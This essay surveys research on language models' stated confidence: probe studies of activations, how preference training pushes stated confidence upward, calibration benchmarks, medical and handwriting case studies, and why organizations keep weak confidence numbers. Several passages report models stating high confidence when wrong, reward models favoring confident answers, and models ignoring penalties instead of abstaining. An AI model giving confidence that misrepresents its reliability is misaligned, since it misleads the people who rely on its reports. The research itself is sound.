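As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Researchers with a copy of the model can record the activations, check whether they predict something, such as whether an answer is correct, and change them to see how the output changes. A common tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict one property. The weights define a direction, and the cosine between two directions measures how closely they align, from 1 (the same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

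In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked on new questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, close to zero, as it would be for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The model's activations contained usable information about its likely accuracy, but its stated confidence seemed to depend on something else.

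Miao and Ungar then computed the confidence and accuracy directions another way. For confidence, they subtracted the average activations in low-confidence cases from those in high-confidence cases, and they did the same for accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a confidence number, the cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26. When the prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one pass, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the directions were opposed. They call this "reasoning contamination".

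The name may be misleading. The combined prompt asked for the number before the solution, and the researchers recorded the activations before the model had written anything. No reasoning had taken place yet, so the reversal seems to come from the request to do both tasks. The two extreme values also come from different layers, although the cosine was negative at every layer under the combined prompt. If the effect holds in commercial models, it matters a good deal, because asking for the answer and the number together costs the least.

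In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that push its confidence number up. They had two models, each with 3 billion parameters (the values set by training), answer factual questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the right one and asked for the rating again. In the cases where this sharply lowered the model's preference for high numbers, they traced which components were responsible. About 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections accounted for roughly three quarters of that preference.

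A control experiment makes it unlikely that these components detect errors in some backwards way. They respond to whether the answer is the model's own, and are largely insensitive to whether it is correct. In one example, the model had answered "architect" when asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, a politician. Replacing the model's answer with a plausible wrong one, such as "priest", lowered the components' preference for high numbers by an average of 7.7 on their internal scale. The correct answer lowered it by 8.5, and an unrelated answer such as "board game" lowered it by 8.7.

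This describes only the components, not the whole model. Zhao and colleagues chose cases in which the truth lowered confidence. In other cases the truth raised it, and none of the ten most important components in those cases were among the ten they had found before. Another part of the model may well respond to correctness.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*. Working mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found that the model computes its confidence at the line break right after its answer, before any request for a rating. They took the activations at that line break from a question with low stated confidence and transplanted them into one with high stated confidence. The second question's stated confidence fell, although the question and its answer hadn't changed.

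Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether stated confidence merely restates token probability. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations from one layer, taken after the answer, explained 38%. They take this as evidence that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

A richer signal isn't necessarily more accurate. In the same experiments, the average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the stated confidence did.

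Kumaran's later experiments suggest an answer. A model answered a question and stated its confidence, then later saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Across eight models, stated confidence predicted this choice clearly better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models without reasoning, Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would give the answer, but predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance.

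This largely reconciles the studies. Stated confidence can draw on much more than token probabilities, as Kumaran and colleagues found, but the additional information reflects how committed the model is to its answer, not whether the answer is true. The components that Zhao and colleagues traced fit this explanation because they respond to the model's own answer whether or not it is correct.

Researchers still disagree about where the information on accuracy gets lost. Miao and Ungar think the model has it but fails to use it when writing the number. But Kumaran found that in Gemma 4, the activations right after the answer already predicted the later choice to commit far better than they predicted correctness, which suggests that much of the information is lost earlier. The experiments don't settle this, because Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances before answering, while Kumaran's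 rated an answer they had already given.

All the work on activations used models whose internals outsiders can inspect. Miao and Ungar's models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they say it is unknown whether the near-zero cosine holds in larger models. Zhao and colleagues repeated part of their own work at 7 billion parameters. Nobody outside the companies can run the same tests on the leading closed models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found, in one comparison, that these models' stated confidence was more informative than that of open models.

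### How preference training raises the number

After a model has learned to predict text, its maker usually trains it further on human preferences. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The maker then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, the language model will learn to sound confident.

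In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor high confidence scores. They added random scores to two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether people had preferred or rejected the original answer, so they weren't using the score as a sign of quality.

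Leng and colleagues compared two language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence varied fairly widely before this training and was mostly high afterward.

The bias may come more from a dislike of hedging than from a preference for certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added certainty 0.82, and statements with added doubt −1.86. In the training data, people tended to reject expressions of doubt, but they showed no preference for expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the rejected answers. A low confidence number also expresses doubt, so people and reward models would probably mark it down too.

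Training by reward can distort the other two sources as well, even when the reward is for correct answers and nobody cares about tone. Suppose a model meets many questions on which its favorite answer is right 70% of the time and its second choice is right the other 30%. A model that learns to predict text does best by giving the favorite a probability of 0.7. A model that earns one point for each right answer, and gives the favorite with probability $p$, expects to earn

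$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. It should always give the favorite. Its token probabilities then approach 100% and its repeated answers all agree, while it is still right only 70% of the time.

Experiments on small models have found similar results. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B stayed well calibrated after training on example answers but became worse calibrated after reward or preference training on the same data. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model asked to check its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before preference training and about 45% afterwards. The chat format has a related effect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe research in which instruction-trained models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

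The damage to calibration varies, though. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that a model trained by reward had poorly calibrated confidence before it reasoned, but gave the most useful confidence signal of the models compared after it finished. Makers can also train a model specifically to state calibrated confidence. A buyer therefore can't infer much from a model's preference training, since nearly every commercial model has had it.

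### How the request shapes the reply

The wording of a request alone can change the number a lot. To collect examples of high and low confidence, Miao and Ungar added different notes to the same request, meant to draw out different levels of confidence. They used questions for which the same model had stated more than 75% confidence with some notes and less than 25% with others.

Prompting can improve a model's confidence numbers. Hsiao told models that they had been consistently overconfident and asked them to argue both sides before deciding. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this spread the scores more evenly and more than halved the calibration error. The same instructions made older models less accurate, so a prompt that improves one model's numbers may harm another's results.

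The form of the reply matters too. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that would predict which children reported to a welfare hotline would be reported again. Some of the children in the records had received help after the first report, which could make them look safer than they would have been without it. Zhang and Coston then asked each model how confident it was that its choice of records avoided this distortion. One version of the question asked for a percentage, and the other offered four categories from "Very confident" to "Not at all confident". Both allowed "N/A" if the code didn't try to avoid the distortion.

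For 331 of 1,260 responses, asking for a percentage produced "N/A", while asking for a category produced a level of confidence. The reverse happened only four times. The code and the preceding conversation were identical in each pair, so about a quarter of the time the form of the question determined whether the buyer would see any level of confidence.

Zhang and Coston warn that the two questions also differed in their wording and options, so the percentage scale may not be the cause. Some models may have used "Not at all confident" to mean "N/A", and another 36 replies included both. If most of the 331 replies chose "Not at all confident", the inconsistency is milder than it looks.

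The models answered "N/A" to the percentage question far more often when their code failed to deal with the distortion (306 of 410 responses) than when it dealt with it properly (104 of 830). A form that accepts only a number could not record that reply.

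## How well stated confidence tracks correct answers

Training can make a model's stated confidence more or less reliable, so the only way to find out how reliable it is for a particular model is to test it. Developers rarely publish such tests. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed how preference training affected calibration, but that later releases didn't continue the practice.

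Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports a related test. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 factual questions on 41 topics, without web access, and counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The share right minus the share wrong was 0.57, slightly below the previous model, Mythos 5, but within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The test helps a buyer who wants to know whether a model will admit that it doesn't know, but it doesn't measure calibration because it doesn't score stated confidence percentages.

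Researchers outside the AI companies have measured how well stated confidence percentages match the rate of correct answers, on models up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, and stated confidence has changed enough between releases that the earlier results may not apply to these models.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote the questions without AI help, and the team has kept them private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 of each type:

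- Mathematics questions take several steps, such as finding the third decimal digit of √867, multiplying it by √456 and rounding.
- Spatial questions describe a physical scene, such as a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom, which somebody turns upside down onto a table.
- Word-lookup questions ask for an exact word from a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*.
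- "Unknowable" questions ask for facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Each model answered the questions three times, choosing one of four options and stating the probability that its choice was right. One human volunteer did the same once, with internet access and one minute per question. The last column of the table gives the Brier score (lower is better) that each would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

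| | Right | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
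| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
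| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with somebody who picks an option at random and always states 25%. That person's expected Brier score is

$$0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser, partly because the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration. A system that always states its own accuracy $a$ as its confidence scores $a(1-a)$, so if it is right half the time, it scores 0.25. That is worse than the random guesser's score, although the system gets twice as many questions right.

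The last column is a fairer comparison, because a model can beat it only if its confidence numbers separate right answers from wrong ones. Twelve of the 15 models did. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five that lost to the guesser, but its 0.191 is clearly better than the 0.220 it would have got from a constant figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, well below the 0.143 it would have got by always stating 82.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 0.103 but with fewer right answers, so its confidence numbers contributed more to its score than Gemini's did.

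A model that fails this comparison may still have useful numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost exactly the same as a constant figure would have, but its ECE was 0.198. In Murphy's decomposition, the penalty for miscalibration is at least the square of the ECE, about 0.039, and the credit for sorting answers must be about as large as the penalty to offset it. Even a credit of 0.039 is slightly more than the hypothetical Two-level system received, so relabelling could make the numbers useful. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite looks much less promising. Its confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%, and had little relation to whether it was right.

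Two models scored 0.002 better than the volunteer, but their own scores varied by more than that from run to run. One person with a search engine also doesn't represent people in general. The volunteer's figures are slightly inconsistent too, since accuracy on the four question types was 88%, 92%, 56% and 28%, which averages 66%, not 70.5%.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, and that more reasoning helps. Raw Brier scores support this, but larger models also get more answers right. Measured against the last column, GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini improved on a constant figure by slightly more than the full GPT-5 did. Some of Nano's improvement may come from the scoring rules, since it refused 18.7% of the questions and the researchers counted every refusal as a guess at 25%. Most refusals across all the models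 were on word-lookup questions, and the majority of those were about copyright.

There is also only modest evidence that more reasoning helps. GPT-5 did worse on its low reasoning setting than on standard, but no better on high. Newer models don't always do better either. Flash-Lite was one of Google's newest models in the test and did the worst of all 15.

### Three handwritten answers

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for the best score in ConfidenceBench, did badly on a different task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45, and state their confidence. Lee used these answers because they run against stereotype. The 17-year-old wrote formally about happiness as a concept with many interpretations, and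 the 45-year-old wanted season tickets to ice hockey.

Random matching would get a third of the answers right. The accuracy and confidence figures below come from the plainest version of the task, and the correlations also include three versions with a little added context. A correlation of 1 would mean confidence rose in perfect step with correctness, and a correlation of 0 would mean they were unrelated.

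| | Right | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Three of the six models performed at or near chance while stating 73% to 88% confidence on average. Only Claude Fable 5 was reliably more confident when it was right, though the relationship between confidence and correctness was very weak. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relationship, and the other three tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

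GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within about a point of its accuracy, while GPT-4o, which the same company had released two years earlier, was overconfident by 60 points. Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample. But its confidence numbers didn't help identify its mistakes, so on this task it behaved much like the hypothetical Flat-80.

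Claude Fable 5's confidence numbers, by contrast, were far too low, and they didn't track its accuracy when the context changed. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when Lee added that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", but it got everything right when Lee instead reminded it that people adapt their writing to their audience. Its confidence averaged 68% across all the versions and typically varied by only about seven points.

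Lee collected 3,225 usable responses, but all of them concern the same three texts. A model that states high confidence about one misleading text will show a negative correlation, and a different text might reverse it. Lee chose the texts to be misleading, had no human judges for comparison, and describes the work as a case study showing that the failure can happen, without estimating how often it does. Still, the study shows that a good result like Gemini 3.1 Pro's in ConfidenceBench doesn't guarantee informative numbers on another task.

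### When the right answer isn't on the list

Changing the answer options can similarly worsen calibration, even when the questions stay the same. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 answered 82.8% of the ordinary questions correctly, and its stated confidence averaged 80.9%, with an ECE of only 0.040. Only about a fifth of its wrong answers came with high confidence, defined as above 80%, compared with more than four-fifths of GPT-4o's. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right half the time, with stated confidence of nearly 99%.

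The researchers then added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Stated confidence hardly changed, which they count as a failure to recognize uncertainty. That seems unfair in GPT-5's case, because the questions were as complete as before and its accuracy didn't fall. Lowering its confidence in response to the warning would have made it less well calibrated.

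In their other experiment, they replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose the new option only 19% of the time, but its average confidence fell only to 69%. It was now overconfident by 50 points, though its confidence had been within two points of its accuracy before the change. GPT-4o chose the new option more often, 38% of the time, but stated 86% confidence on average.

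The researchers call this missing clinical information, but the description of the patient hadn't changed. A doctor could still have worked out the diagnosis and then found that it wasn't on the list. Strictly speaking, "insufficient information" was the wrong reason for rejecting the other options, so a model might have avoided it. The models might have done better with an option reading "none of these".

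The setup resembles a common office problem, a form that lacks the right category. Suppose an insurer's system must label the cause of each claim as storm, fire, theft or accident, and one claim is for a kitchen flooded by a burst pipe. A confidence number that worked well on claims that fit one of those categories could be badly wrong on this one. GPT-5's results are somewhat reassuring, because only about 23% of its wrong answers in this experiment had confidence above 80%, compared with nearly all of Mistral-7B's.

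### Whether models act on their own numbers

A model that states 40% confidence and answers anyway may be perfectly reasonable if mistakes are cheap. If mistakes are expensive, it should abstain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models make this adjustment. They told ten models that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose $\lambda$ points, and the reply "ABSTAIN" would score zero. A model with confidence $c$ should expect to earn

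$$c - (1-c)\lambda$$

by answering, so answering is worthwhile only if

$$c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a mistake loses one point, the model should answer whenever its confidence is at least 50%. That threshold rises to about 91% if a mistake loses 10 points and about 99% if it loses 100.

The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't change the chance of making a mistake. Telling the models explicitly to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

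Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer is compatible with this result. Kumaran compared different questions, while Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a mistake and found that models didn't become more cautious as it rose. A buyer therefore can't rely on a model to abstain when it states low confidence, even if its instructions set a high penalty for errors.

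Wang and colleagues also decided for the models whether to answer or abstain, by applying the formula to their stated confidence after the fact. This raised every model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average score at penalties of 10 or more rose from −0.54 to −0.09 (on a scale that divides the points by $1+\lambda$). But all ten models still scored below zero, which is what a model would get by always abstaining. Their stated confidence was informative enough to prevent many losses, but they were so overconfident that they still lost more points than they gained by answering.

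On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine of the ten models scored above zero under the same rule. The difference between the two tests is mostly in calibration. Gemini 3 Flash had an ECE of 0.058 on GPQA Diamond and 0.506 on Humanity's Last Exam, although its average confidence fell only from 94% to 89%. GPT-5-mini's confidence fell further, from 86% to 69%, but its ECE still rose from 0.087 to 0.567. On the harder questions, both models' confidence fell far less than their accuracy.

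### From test questions to an organization's files

An insurer might reasonably pick a model that did well in ConfidenceBench, but it should expect the model's confidence numbers to be less useful on its own files, partly because its cases are more alike than the benchmark's questions. A quarter of those questions are almost impossible to answer, and a model can raise its score a lot just by identifying them.

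Suppose a system can only tell unknowable questions from ordinary ones. It states 25% on 100 unknowable questions, of which it gets 25 right by luck, and 90% on 300 ordinary questions, of which it gets 270 right. Its Brier score is 0.114 and its AUROC is 0.81, which looks excellent. On ordinary questions alone, the same system would state 90% for every answer. Its AUROC would fall to 0.5, though its Brier score would improve to 0.09 because the questions are easier. Claude Opus 4.6 probably does more than this, since its confidence numbers were spread across the whole range and its answers were right more often when the numbers were higher. But nobody can tell from the overall score how well it would sort 100 similar water-damage claims.

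Tests can also make models' confidence numbers look less reliable than they would be in an office. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that several leading models failed or, if multiple choice, answered no better than chance. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) page, last updated in August 2025, listed calibration errors from 34 to 89 percentage points for models that were right about 25% of the time at best. Those models are now old, and choosing questions that models get wrong is bound to show a lot of overconfidence. An insurer's files aren't chosen that way, so confidence numbers could be much more reliable there.

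Accuracy also depends on the form of the question. Lee repeated the handwriting task without the three candidate labels and asked the models to estimate each writer's age. Claude Fable 5 had matched the 17-year-old's answer correctly in 33 of 36 attempts, but now its estimate was acceptably close only 26% of the time. Three other models' estimates were never acceptably close. Ruling out two wrong options is easier than producing the right answer without any options, and most office work requires the latter. A confidence number tested on "Did the pipe burst on 3, 5 or 8 March?" might be far too high for "When did the pipe burst?"

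Stated confidence can also be less reliable on unfamiliar material. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper arguing for a different kind of model, cites earlier research in which models' self-assessment was informative on familiar data but got worse on unfamiliar data. Private claims files are probably less familiar to a model than exam questions.

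Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers could report calibration on most existing benchmarks immediately, because those benchmarks already define a right answer. There is no agreed definition of a right answer for long documents, so a vendor could have excellent, honestly measured calibration results on thousands of short questions and still have no evidence about the 87% beside the kitchen summary.

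## Why an organization may want a number it knows is weak

An insurer could learn that nobody has tested the 87% confidence figure beside the kitchen summary and still keep it on the screen. Organizations behaved this way long before language models. The best-known story about this comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. He volunteered during the Second World War and spent more than four years training and serving as a weather officer, according to an interview in Conversable Economist's *Weather Economics and Ken Arrow* (2014).

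*Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time* (Syll, 2014) quotes Arrow's account of colleagues who had to forecast the weather a month ahead. The statisticians in the group found that the forecasts were no better than chance. The forecasters accepted this and asked permission to stop. As Arrow remembered it, the reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but "needs them for planning purposes".

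The general may have had a practical reason to want even bad forecasts. People who order fuel, clothing and ships need to assume the same weather, and a bad forecast can coordinate them as well as a good one. But the average weather for the month would also coordinate them, with smaller errors. Suppose 30% of Novembers are wet. A forecaster who announces "wet" at random 30% of the time and "dry" otherwise, with complete certainty, has an expected Brier score of $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Stating a 30% chance every year halves that to 0.21. If coordination was the only purpose, a table of averages would have served the general better than the forecasts.

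Research in several fields suggests reasons why an organization might keep a number it knows is weak. The number might show that managers decide carefully, satisfy a convention, protect officials whom outsiders distrust, deflect blame, or please people who like confident advice. It might also be more useful than its critics think.

### Information nobody uses

In decision theory, the value of information depends on how much it improves decisions. Suppose a handler can recheck a summary for £20 and catch any error, and each missed error costs the insurer £200. If 20% of summaries are wrong, leaving one unchecked costs £40 on average, so the handler should check them all, at £2,000 per hundred. With Two-level, the hypothetical system that marks 60 summaries at 95% and 40 at 57.5%, the handler can skip the 60. Three of those are wrong, which costs £600, and checking the other 40 costs £800.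 The total is £1,400, so Two-level's numbers save £6 per summary. Flat-80 gives every summary the same number, so the handler would still check them all and save nothing.

Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, observed that organizations don't seem to make this calculation. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) quotes their complaint that people "ask for reports and do not read them", and summarizes their explanations, some of which are mundane. One department often collects information for another without knowing much about what the other needs. Managers know that people will judge their decisions in hindsight, so having too much information is safer than having too little. Staff also log sales and working hours just to notice when something goes wrong, and most of those records never affect a decision.

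The best-known part of their explanation is that gathering evidence makes a manager look competent. People expect good managers to weigh evidence, but outsiders can usually see only whether they gathered it, so a manager with a thick file seems more careful than one with a thin file. The 87% could make the insurer look careful even if no handler ever looked at it, because a board member reading the file would see that somebody had thought about errors.

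This explanation is weaker for AI, because a sign of competence is informative only if competent managers produce it more readily than incompetent ones, and anybody can add a line to a prompt asking for a number from 0 to 100. A board that knew this would learn nothing about a manager's competence from the 87%. The number could still work as a signal if the board doesn't know how easy it is to get, or if leaving it out would look careless.

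Unused information can also have a political cause. *Ignorant Decision Making and Educated Inertia* describes a formal model of organizations whose members disagree about what to do. In the model, leaders who can push a change through without evidence don't collect any, while leaders who need evidence to win agreement do collect it, and often no change follows. For example, a claims director who wants to pay small claims without review might order confidence numbers to persuade a reluctant fraud team, and fail. The numbers would stay on the screen with no apparent use. This explanation fits an untested number better than one that everybody knows is meaningless, because the director must have thought the fraud team might believe it.

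### Procedures kept apart from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many procedures because society regards them as the proper way to run things, whether or not they help. Adopting them brings legitimacy, which brings money and protection from criticism. For example, an organization needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces them. Similarly, perhaps nobody reads or believes an econometric analysis, but it reassures investors, and if the plan fails, managers can use it to show that they decided rationally.

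These procedures often get in the way of the work, so organizations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Staff do the job in their own way while the organization keeps up the official procedure. Because inspection might reveal that the procedure achieves nothing, Meyer and Rowan expect such organizations to minimize inspection and evaluation. They also expect outsiders, such as boards and government agencies, to accept the official picture at face value.

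An insurer that fit this description would add a confidence number because AI systems are expected to have one. Its claims handlers would learn to ignore the number, and the insurer would have a reason besides cost to avoid testing it.

Meyer and Rowan also say that ceremony should matter most where work is hard to appraise. Schools and research departments depend more on following accepted procedures, while firms whose products customers can easily judge succeed by being efficient. If the same is true of AI, buyers should want confidence numbers more for long summaries and memos than for sorting invoices, where mistakes soon come to light. Demand would then be strongest for the numbers that are hardest to test, because nobody has defined a correct answer for a long summary or memo.

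Power (1999) took a similar view of auditing in *The Audit Society*, arguing that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. Legitimacy explains why an organization adopts a dubious measure. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) asked why the measure then survives criticism and spreads, which legitimacy does not explain.

Power's answer is the audit trail, the everyday production of records that somebody could later check. People who produce these records come to treat them as facts about performance, even when they know the records distort it, and they start keeping similar records that nobody required. At the insurer, a handler might copy the 87% into the claim file, a manager might average the figures for a monthly report, and the next annual plan might set a target for the average. Dropping the number would then mean rewriting the report and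 the plan. Power doesn't think the process is purely harmful, because a record can also make something people care about visible enough to manage. For example, a calibration test would need a file of old confidence numbers.

### Distrust and blame

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to strict numerical rules when outsiders don't trust their judgment, because a rule appears to leave no room for favoritism. For example, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and levees, had powerful opponents, including rival agencies, and developed increasingly detailed rules for weighing a project's costs against its benefits. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but they belonged to a secure elite and could use the results with more discretion. British actuaries were similarly confident in the 1850s, when they told Parliament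 that no fixed formula could replace their judgment.

Distrusted officials need a number that doesn't appear to depend on anyone's opinion, so they should care a lot about consistency. Verbalized confidence protects them poorly, because rewording the request can change it. Their opponents may also ask where a figure such as 87% came from. The organizations Meyer and Rowan describe can avoid a test if everyone is too polite to ask for one, but officials with determined critics may have to pay for one.

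In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood studied how officials protect themselves from blame. People blame an official when they think a harm was avoidable and the official was responsible for it. To avoid blame, an official can dispute the harm, have somebody else make the decision, or follow a set procedure that leaves little personal choice to criticize. A confidence number could support the last two defenses, since the vendor's system produced the 87% and the handler only followed the rule for acting on it.

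The same record could also make things worse. If the summary showed 55% and the handler paid the claim anyway, the loss would look more avoidable than it would with no number. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid blame would therefore prefer numbers that are nearly always high, which many models produce, and would prefer not to be told that the numbers are meaningless. In JustTesting's anecdote, the people building the system did tell the clients this, and could bring up the warning after a failure. The clients' cheerful acceptance is slight evidence against blame avoidance as the explanation, unless they expected that nobody would ever ask.

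### A taste for confident advice

The buyer may like confident advice. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people the probability forecasts of two imaginary financial advisers, one well calibrated and one overconfident. People generally preferred the overconfident one. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. A buyer with this habit would choose the overconfident Flat-95 over Flat-80.

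Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons's *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) reports eleven studies with about 4,800 participants. Advisers who said they were "not sure" got worse ratings, as earlier research would suggest. But people didn't rate advisers lower for giving a numerical probability or a range of outcomes. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain.

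This may help explain why buyers prefer percentages to verbal hedges. "70%" conveys a lot of doubt without sounding unsure. But the experiments don't explain why someone would still want the number after being told it measures nothing, because the participants weren't warned of that. They were also choosing for themselves, whereas a company's software buyer may never use the system.

### Weak numbers that still help

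A number that is too weak to trust for a single case can still be useful for a large batch. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 summaries right, and marks its confidence as "higher" for 50 of the 100 and "lower" for the rest. It gets 43 of the "higher" summaries right and 37 of the "lower" ones. The AUROC is 0.59, not far above chance. But a handler with time to check 50 summaries would find 13 of the 20 bad ones by checking the "lower" group, compared with 10 on average by choosing at random, and this takes no extra work if the system already produces the number.

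A buyer might also want to record the numbers now and test them later. Storing a figure beside each answer takes little effort, and once the outcomes are known, somebody can check whether the figures were informative and, if so, relabel them. This is a good reason to accept an untested number, but not to show it to handlers before anyone has tested it.

An organization may also ask for a number because its software requires one. Older claims software, for example, may reject any record without a score. Any number would do, even the same one every time, so a warning that it meant nothing wouldn't matter.

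### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. A team places each risk in a cell, which determines the risk's priority, often shown as a traffic-light color. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that national and international standards had led many organizations and consultants to adopt these grids, although little research had tested whether they improve decisions. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When more frequent hazards tend to be milder, the matrix can do worse than a random ranking.

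A grid with four cells is enough to show how. Let $p$ be the chance of a loss this year and $s$ its size as a share of £100,000, and call either one "high" if it is at least 0.5. A risk that is low on both gets low priority, and a risk that is high on one gets medium priority. Now suppose an insurer's risks all lie on the line $s = 0.75 - p$, so that frequent losses are small. The expected loss is

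$$p(0.75 - p) \times £100{,}000$$

A 40% chance of losing £35,000 has an expected loss of £14,000 and gets low priority. A 65% chance of losing £10,000 has an expected loss of £6,500 and gets medium priority. Every other pair of a low-priority and a medium-priority risk on the line is also ranked in the wrong order, whereas tossing a coin would rank half of them correctly. The expected loss is above £12,500 for all the low-priority risks and no more than £12,500 for all the medium-priority ones.

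People kept using risk matrices after Cox's criticism. Thirteen years later, *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) described matrices as so common that everyone "accepts and uses them without question", and noted that people particularly praise them when there is little or no data.

The role of standards fits Meyer and Rowan's explanation well. But a matrix is also quick and easy to understand, and the meeting where a team fills it in may be useful even if the colors aren't. Cox showed mathematically how matrices can fail, but a manager whose frequent risks are also the severe ones might use one for years without seeing it go badly wrong.

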